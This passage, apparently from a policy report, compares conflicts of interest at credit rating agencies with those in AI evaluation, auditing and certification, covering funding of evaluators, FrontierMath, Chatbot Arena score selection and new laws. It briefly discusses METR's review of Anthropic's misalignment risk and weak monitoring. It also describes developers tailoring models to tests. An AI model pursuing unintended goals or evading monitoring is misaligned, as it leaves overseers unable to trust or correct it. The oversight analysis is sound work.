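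Agencies can become stricter without becoming more accurate. Suppose an agency rates 1,000 companies, of which 20 will default within a year. It gives 100 of them speculative-grade ratings, and 18 of those default, so the other 82 ratings are false warnings. If it then moves another 50 companies into speculative grade and one of them defaults, it has caught one more default but given 49 more false warnings.

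Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves. Dodd-Frank raised the penalties for ratings that turned out to be too generous, partly by making agencies easier to sue, but did much less to punish those that were too harsh. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which fits this explanation if Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect there.

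deHaan (2017), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Corporate ratings performed better after the crisis than before it, even though investors relied on them less. The studies ask somewhat different questions. deHaan looked at the change after the crisis as a whole, when the agencies had also suffered public disgrace and revised their methods, while Dimitrov and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of one law. Neither can settle whether the reforms worked where they were most needed, because both examined corporate bonds, whose ratings had never been badly inflated.

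### What the examiners still find

The SEC's yearly examinations offer more direct evidence about conflicts. In an early round, one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and four smaller ones had failed to separate analysis from business, according to Carrier Management (2013). GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* reports that the SEC also found that one agency had delayed downgrading several structured deals so that the issuers had time to restructure them and avoid the downgrade.

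Problems of this kind have continued. The examinations that ended in September 2024, which mostly covered conduct in 2023, found apparent breaches at eight of the ten NRSROs. The SEC's staff classed three of the findings as serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of ratings:

- At a large agency, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and eventually dismissed the analyst.
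- A medium-sized agency had failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower, although several committees had reviewed the rating.
- At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and the agency hurriedly called a committee to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

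A year earlier, the examiners had found that a small agency judged its analysts' performance by a system that rewarded speed regardless of quality and seemed designed to meet sales targets. The agency dropped the system, but the examiners still saw weaknesses that could affect its ratings. One large agency and one medium-sized agency had also failed to record why their rating of an asset-backed security differed from the one their model implied.

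Most of the other findings concerned paperwork, complaints procedures and directors using personal email. These were much milder than what investigators found in the agencies' files from 2006, though routine examinations are less intrusive than a two-year Senate inquiry. The SEC doesn't name the agencies in these reports, so investors can't tell whose ratings to trust less, and an agency caught breaking the rules loses little of its reputation.

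ESMA names the firms it fines. In 2021 it fined Moody's European subsidiaries about €3.7 million over ratings of firms linked to Moody's large shareholders. That conflict came from the agency's ownership and would have existed no matter who paid for the ratings.

### Private ratings for insurers

The most serious accusations of rating inflation now concern private ratings, often called private letter ratings, which an agency gives only to the borrower or to selected investors. SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), from a trade body for the securitisation industry, explains that contracts restrict who may see them. The disclosures that American rules require with each rating go to the same small group. Private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies, had grown to an estimated $1.5 trillion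 to $2 trillion by the end of 2024.

Insurers buy many of these loans and need ratings for them. Under the system run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of state regulators, an unrated loan falls into the category that requires the most capital. An insurer can pay the NAIC's own valuation office to assess the loan, or use a rating from an NRSRO. The NAIC treats all NRSROs' ratings equally, so a AAA from a firm with 20 analysts lowers the capital charge as much as one from Moody's.

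Scope Ratings (2026), a German agency that competes with several of the firms involved, collected press reports on private ratings in a filing to ESMA, including Financial Times articles on an NAIC study. The study found that the number of privately rated securities held by American insurers rose from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023, when small agencies rated 86 per cent of them. The private ratings were on average 2.7 notches higher than the NAIC valuation office's own assessments: 3 notches higher for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Of the 109 securities that moved from an assessment by the office to a private rating in 2023, 80 per cent received a higher rating and 4 per cent a lower one.

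KBRA called the study "statistically unsound", and in May 2025 the NAIC withdrew it for further editing. There is good reason for caution about the 109 securities, because an insurer has most to gain from a second opinion when it thinks the valuation office has been too harsh. Most of the new ratings would therefore be higher even if every agency were honest. The office may also be stricter than it should be. But the same selection makes rating shopping a problem, and here too outsiders can't see which ratings the insurer turned down.

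In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also warned that commercial pressure on smaller agencies might have systematically inflated private ratings. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (June 2026) reported new research that found the understatement was systematic. One research firm, quoted by the Financial Times, estimated that if private ratings fell to the NAIC's level, American life insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion of capital to keep their existing buffers.

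The agencies reply that they treat private and public ratings alike. KBRA (2026) found that its private and public ratings had been almost equally stable, with scores of 96.1 and 96 per cent. But stable ratings can be too high, and many private loans have not been through a long recession. KBRA's chief rating officer has said the firm would welcome full regulation of its private ratings in Europe, where EU regulation excludes them.

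The evidence suggests that ratings are probably inflated in at least part of this market, but it doesn't establish by how much. A convincing test would compare private ratings with later defaults, but few outsiders have the data.

### The trouble at Egan-Jones

Egan-Jones, which once offered an alternative to issuer payment, became the most criticised of these agencies. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that it issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about one rating per analyst every two working days. Egan-Jones says that many of its ratings are updates, that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for a new deal, and that defaults on the private debt it has rated are far lower than its ratings would predict.

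BlackRock and the private credit firm Blue Owl specifically ruled out Egan-Jones's ratings in some fund documents, and Bermuda's financial regulator removed the firm from its list of recognised agencies in January 2026. In March the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). The firm had applied to regain the right, lost in 2013, to rate government and asset-backed securities. The SEC rejected the application on 12 August, and Egan-Jones (2026) set out how it planned to qualify in future. The firm remains registered to rate companies, insurers and financial institutions, so insurers can still use those ratings.

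Egan-Jones says it is independent because its income comes mainly from investors rather than issuers. This is a weak defence in this market, because an insurer that pays for a rating on a loan it holds wants a high one to reduce its capital requirement.

The NAIC has begun to respond by relying less on agency ratings. In 2024 it adopted a procedure that lets its staff challenge a rating and replace it with their own assessment. That year it also began planning checks on the agencies, to end what it called "blind reliance" on them. It set out tougher oversight of private credit and ratings in September 2026, according to Beinsure's *NAIC tightens oversight of private credit and insurer investments* (2026).

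### Why issuers still pay

The issuer-pays model survived partly because investors could still copy ratings without paying for them, a problem that had helped end the subscription model. Returning to subscriptions would also have put ratings behind a paywall while lawmakers were demanding more disclosure.

Congress considered a more drastic change, in which an independent body would assign agencies to structured deals, but it left the decision to the SEC, which studied the idea and never adopted it. Most corporate ratings had held up reasonably well through the crisis, which made it harder to argue for replacing the whole system. Investors have also kept naming the big agencies in their guidelines, so an issuer that stops paying Moody's or S&P risks losing buyers for its bonds.

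## Who pays the organisations that evaluate AI today?

AI developers pay for only part of the outside testing of their models. Donors support some of the best-known evaluators of the most advanced ("frontier") models, governments support others, and commercial firms charge the companies they assess. An evaluator that refuses developers' fees avoids the rating agencies' main conflict of interest, but it still needs access to developers' systems, it often hires their former staff, and its backers may own shares in them. Developers' money may soon become more important, because in December 2026 six large AI companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and each company can choose its own.

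### Donations, contracts and fees

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. According to its funding statement, it relies on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* adds that the organisation cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction.

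METR does accept help in kind from developers, who give it what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and developers charge by the token. Without the free ones, METR would have to pay to use the models with donors' money.

METR once had a looser rule on gifts from employees of AI companies. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She said METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

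Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and studies AI trends, takes money from more sources. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but that it also has contracts with AI companies such as Google, government agencies including Britain's science and technology department, and organisations affected by AI, such as the Electric Power Research Institute. Payments from affected organisations are the closest in these statements to investor payment, because those organisations want the research for their own planning and have no model to sell.

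Commercial assessors mostly use something like the issuer-pays model. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) recently announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests and a certificate for AI agents. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's security controls. Business customers often ask to see this report before they buy software, but the software company hires and pays the accountant.

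Donations avoid the copying problem that hurt rating subscriptions, because a donor who wants the public to know about a risk is glad when people repeat the finding. But donations may not pay for enough staff. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, especially given how much AI companies were offering researchers. The rating agencies also struggled to pay for enough analysts before they began charging issuers.

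### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's work for OpenAI shows how a developer's money can compromise a test even when nobody inflates a score. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about that support.

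Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded to the criticism on the LessWrong forum in January 2025. He said that Epoch had agreed not to disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch was keeping back another set that OpenAI had not seen.

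When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems. The public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. The lower score therefore does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

OpenAI ran the December test itself, so Epoch had no score to inflate. OpenAI's money had bought a period of secrecy and early access to the questions. In the mortgage boom, a bank that knew how an agency's model worked could design a deal that barely passed. A developer that has a test's questions and answers could similarly tailor its model to the test, or accidentally include them in its training data. Outsiders then have to trust that the developer did neither, which defeats much of the purpose of an outside test.

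### Access to models

A developer can constrain an evaluator even without paying it, as METR's first tests of frontier models show. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns that nobody should regard METR as having audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release a model.

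Evaluators have published much more since then, but developers still largely set the terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer does give deeper access, it usually does so under an individual contract that the public cannot see, and it can substantially influence what the evaluator examines, when, and what gets published.

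An evaluator that publishes a harsh report could therefore lose its next invitation. A rating agency deciding whether to inflate a rating had to weigh an extra fee against the risk to its reputation. An evaluator that lives on donations weighs future access, rather than a fee, against that risk. Access may be harder to replace, because there are only a few frontier developers and only Anthropic can let METR test an unreleased Claude. But donors also give the evaluator more reason to be honest, because they expect independent work and may be more willing to fund an evaluator known for being tough. An issuer has no such reason to hire a tough rating agency.

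METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest that this can work. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals nobody intended. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

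METR thus criticised a company whose cooperation it needs, partly based on material the company had shown it in private. METR published another assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, so the criticism did not end the relationship at once, though the two had probably arranged that assessment earlier. It helped that METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and a review that found the risk to be high would have been a harder test for both. One tough review also can't show how often evaluators soften their findings, since a softened report looks like any other favourable one.

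### Staff, shareholders and donors

People move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced these links for the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that includes METR. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at a charity that funds work on AI risk.

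Former employees of frontier developers may be the best people to hire as evaluators, because few others know how a developer works from the inside. The prospect of a future job at a developer is a more worrying conflict than past employment. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia's *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to other agencies' ratings, but did not do so for the other companies they covered. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer faces a similar temptation, and AI companies pay far more than most nonprofits can.

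*AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, prohibits the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Evaluators also state on a checklist whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

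Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this question misses most of the conflicts that matter. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman found several conflicts that the question missed. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the checklist question was "no". Another researcher had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

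The first case is less damning than it sounds, because METR seems to have told its readers about the job talks. Bak-Coleman's link for them leads to the disclosures in METR's own report. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts may also cover a job offer that no question on the checklist mentions. But an evaluator can more easily leave something out when deciding what is relevant than when answering a direct question. Adding questions about the past few years and about pending offers would take almost no effort.

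Disclosure is also a weak remedy for this conflict. A reader who learns that one member of a team was talking to Anthropic about a job can't tell which findings, if any, to discount. Taking that person off the assessment would have removed the conflict.

Shareholdings can bias an evaluator for or against a developer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its "embedded" assessors, which work inside a developer. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still owns it, but would allow the assessment. Bak-Coleman stresses that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The worry here is that an assessor might be too harsh on OpenAI, much as a subscriber with a short position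 might want a low credit rating. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competitor of the company in question may discuss the relevant recommendations but not vote on them.

Donors can have stakes in developers too, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose them. METR's list of supporters contains two likely examples. In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Eric Schmidt had taken part. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Either may since have sold or given away his shares.

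Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if shareholders in BP and Shell paid for the body that inspected oil companies. Many would distrust it, but the comparison leaves out what METR's donors seem to want. Tallinn has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and a donor with that fear may be more pleased by an alarming report than a reassuring one. That would also be a bias, but in the opposite direction from the one that ruined mortgage ratings. METR also has many donors, which should limit any one donor's influence. Bak-Coleman's strongest point is about trust. METR's own policy is to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust its work materially less, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what its donors own.

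### What auditors themselves propose

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. It defines such an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, using private information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including the models it sells, how it uses models internally and how it makes decisions.

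Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. If every auditor insisted on the same access and freedom to report, a developer would gain less by looking for one who would accept a narrower inspection, though it could still look for one who would judge it more leniently.

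Auditors would answer to an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The rating agencies had no comparable supervisor until after the 2008 crisis. The paper is less definite about payment. It recommends urgently exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and it includes AI companies among those who should fund research on audit quality.

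The paper also defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the top level. The best current work reaches only the first level, and the paper says that the top two are not yet feasible. Even a completely independent auditor could therefore miss something a developer deliberately hid. Rating agencies similarly depended on the information that issuers gave them.

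Many of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC, that could sell or carry out such audits. They would benefit from a larger market for auditing. But waiting periods, disclosure and a supervisor who could disqualify auditors would make their work harder, so self-interest alone does not explain the plan.

### The White House accord

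The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may soon create much of the demand for such auditors. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside assessor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

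Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's short clause on outside assessors, which commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence, say who is qualified, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism is correct, because a developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing.

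In early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors may end up checking.

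The companies will also set those standards themselves. An auditor who checks only whether controls operate as intended could give a good report to a company with badly designed controls. The SEC's examiners have the same limitation when they review rating agencies' methods.

If the companies pay their auditors, which is the obvious arrangement, a specialist firm could quickly become dependent on them. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17 per cent of its revenue from each. If the SEC's 10 per cent limit for rating agencies applied, the firm could not work for any of them. A big accounting or testing company would easily stay under the limit because it has thousands of other clients, but it may know less about frontier models.

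The board committee offers some protection, because it will receive the auditor's reports directly and the executives responsible for a problem will find it harder to hide the reports. A private report to directors may also be franker than a public certificate, because the directors need to know if a model might break into other companies' computers and nobody is using the report to sell anything. The danger grows once a developer starts to advertise its results. It could then commission several assessments and publicise the most favourable, as banks did with ratings, and the clause on outside assessors does not prevent this.

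### California's two new laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, three weeks before the accord. One, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

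The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that lawmakers loosened the rules on changing jobs before they passed the bill.

| Rule | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Auditor takes a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned while taking part in the audit, along with seeking or negotiating for a job |
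| Auditor used to work for the audited company | Banned from auditing it for 12 months | No fixed period |
| Other interests in the audited company | No general rule in the summary | Banned if they could reasonably be expected to impair independence |

The enacted rule on jobs is stricter than AEF-1 in one respect. An auditor who discussed a job with Anthropic while auditing it would break the California law, but could still answer "no" to the AEF-1 question. However, the law allows those talks to start the day after the audit ends. The earlier draft included 12-month bans on moving between auditor and company in either direction, the kind of waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the enacted law does not.

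The general ban on interests that impair independence is broader than anything in the draft's summary and could cover shares or consulting work. In theory it could also cover the audit fee, which might be a small firm's largest financial interest. But AB 1405 regulates people who advertise and sell audits, so it presumably allows them to charge for their work. The summary mentions no public body that would choose or pay the auditor, so the developer seems to be free to do both. AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing. At the rating agencies, many analysts' complaints became public only when investigators obtained their emails.

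Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of AB 1405's independence rules, presumably because they already have their own professional rules. If one of them breaks the law, the state's accountancy board must investigate.

The other law, SB 813, is closer to the old system of recognised rating agencies. California will in effect tell the public which evaluators are competent, as the SEC did when it first recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature.

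An early draft would have gone much further. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private certifiers, each with its own plan for reducing risk. If the developer of a certified model was sued over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Even an inaccurate certificate would therefore have been valuable to a developer, who could have chosen the certifier with the easiest plan if several were approved. The draft also required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers. The summary of the enacted law mentions neither the presumption nor those rules. Lawmakers removed the main reason to shop for a lenient certifier and left the agency to decide how independent approved certifiers must be.

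## Would paid certification of AI truthfulness face the same conflict?

A certifier that AI developers chose and paid would face much the same temptation as a rating agency to judge its customers generously. It would depend on a few large customers who could take their business elsewhere, and even an honest test of truthfulness would leave plenty of room for leniency. The main difference is that outsiders can test a released model in an afternoon, whereas investors in mortgage securities often waited years to learn whether a rating was sound. But quick discovery may not be enough to protect the public, since sellers of paid trust certificates have stayed in business long after outsiders exposed their failings.

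Nobody yet sells a general certificate of AI truthfulness, so the evidence has to come from similar businesses. The most useful cases are a public ranking of AI models, privacy seals for websites, and the security reports that software companies buy from accountants.

### A few developers and many certifiers

The market for the most advanced AI models is at least as concentrated as the market for subprime deals was. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips.

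There are far more potential AI certifiers than credit rating agencies. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market alone. Most of them probably couldn't test a frontier model properly, but a developer unhappy with one certifier would have others to try. Many assessors are also small, and an article in Tech Policy Press warns that they could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

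Concentration is lower among businesses that build products on other companies' models, such as a bank with a customer service chatbot. A certifier with a thousand such small customers would lose little revenue if any one of them left.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds that under the main American proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. One of these proposals is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. However, *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, points out that existing assurance rules distinguish the party that commissions an audit from the party being audited. A regulator, rather than the developer, could commission the audit.

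Working closely with a customer can also make a certifier more lenient, even if the customer never threatens to leave. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. The law professor Lilian Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Mählmann found that companies with longer rating agency relationships got better credit ratings, which suggests that the worry is reasonable.

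### What the fee pays for

A rating agency normally collected its full fee for a mortgage deal only if it issued the ratings. An AI certifier could avoid this by charging the same fee whether or not the model passed. But it would still want the developer's business for the next model, so a fixed fee would weaken the conflict without removing it.

An auditor's fees can come to depend on the result even if no contract links the two, as has happened in the market for SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess software companies' security controls. Software companies want these reports quickly, and automated platforms now help them gather the evidence and often refer them to an auditor. The Journal of Accountancy warned in February 2026 that an auditor's independence is open to question if the referring platform promises clients favourable outcomes. An auditor who fails too many of those clients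 can expect fewer referrals.

There is decent evidence that quality has suffered. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes audits that had identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, says such work breaches professional standards. It has told the accountants who review other firms' audits that checking one file is often not enough, and that they should compare several, often about five, when they see warning signs. It also planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews early, from June 2026. The AICPA's warnings are more credible because it has no obvious reason to criticize a product its own members sell.

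In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that sold automated compliance, of faking evidence and using auditors who rubber-stamped its reports (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, the group said that 493 of the 494 reports it examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve denies the allegations, and nobody has proved them. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he stands to gain from distrust of SOC 2.

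If the accusation is true, anyone who compared two of the reports would have noticed the repeated text. But a customer would ordinarily see only its own supplier's report, and the accusers worked from a leaked spreadsheet. To make similar problems easier to detect, certifiers of AI truthfulness would need to publish their evidence.

SOC 2 matters here because the AICPA and AIUC have already attached it to a certificate for AI agents. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with AIUC, covers the company's plans to arrange financial incentives to avoid the rating agencies' race to the bottom.

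A certifier might also sell advice on how to pass. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls it a serious conflict of interest for the same organisation to act as both auditor and consultant. If a truthfulness certifier had helped a developer reduce its model's false statements, it would be assessing the results of its own advice.

### Testing 27 models and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines these votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

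*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) showed that Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions just before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no academic laboratory doing this in the same period, and suspect that Arena told only some developers that private testing was available.

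To find out how much this helps, they secretly submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score could be off by about 20 points in either direction, so the gap could easily be luck, but a developer who can choose between the scores can publish the higher one. If the 20-point margins are 95 per cent ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, by the same arithmetic as rating shopping.

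Real versions differ, which gives a developer more to choose from. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and picking the best version before release is normal product development. The paper's simulations suggest gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 versions, but the larger gain appears with the smaller number of versions, so neither figure is very reliable.

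Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer could train a model to do well in the ranking. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test closely related to Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer who knew what a truthfulness certifier was likely to ask could do something similar.

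Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few contests. They disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for others to repeat.

Arena began as an academic project that relied on free votes from the public. Developers could hide bad results, which distorted its grades even though nobody bought a grade. A fee would give a certifier another reason to let developers do this. Suppose a model is slightly too inaccurate to deserve a pass, but has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer can have it tested ten separate times and reveal only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

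User votes would also be a poor basis for a certificate of truthfulness. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that rankings like Arena's measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. Someone who doesn't know the answer may well prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I'm not sure".

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

The closest case of paid trust certification online is TRUSTe, a company that charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal using data from the firm SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware.

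Among roughly half a million popular websites, 5.4 per cent of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it. About 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy sites had the seal, but only 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy ones did, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it.

Edelman blames adverse selection. Sites with bad practices had good reason to want a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it concluded that none required a member site to change anything.

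The problem also grew over time. By Edelman's measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. The figures for the 1990s are rough because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. The increase fits the idea that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could then exploit by buying the seal. Mathis and colleagues' model of rating agencies has a similar cycle.

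TRUSTe disputed the finding in a blog reply to an early version of the study (TRUSTe, 2006), writing that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful site had to make changes first. It also had a fair point that its rules concerned privacy and did not ban heavy emailing or bundled advertising software, so some of the bad sites may have met them in full. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. AI developers could benefit from the same misunderstanding if users assumed that a model that passed a test of simple facts also gave reliable medical advice.

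A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified but showed no sign of TRUSTe's problem. It cost up to $7,000 a year and examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, about 1 per cent, though the sample is too small to prove that they were better than average. However, BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined, while the more lenient TRUSTe continued.

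In 2014 TRUSTe settled charges brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every site each year, but according to the complaint, it skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check.

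TRUSTe had more than a thousand customers for most of this period, and none could have paid more than a tiny share of its income. S&P argued that having 37,000 issuers kept it independent, and the same argument would have applied to TRUSTe. A certifier can evidently become lenient without a dominant customer if strictness costs money and deters applicants in general.

### What a truthfulness test can measure

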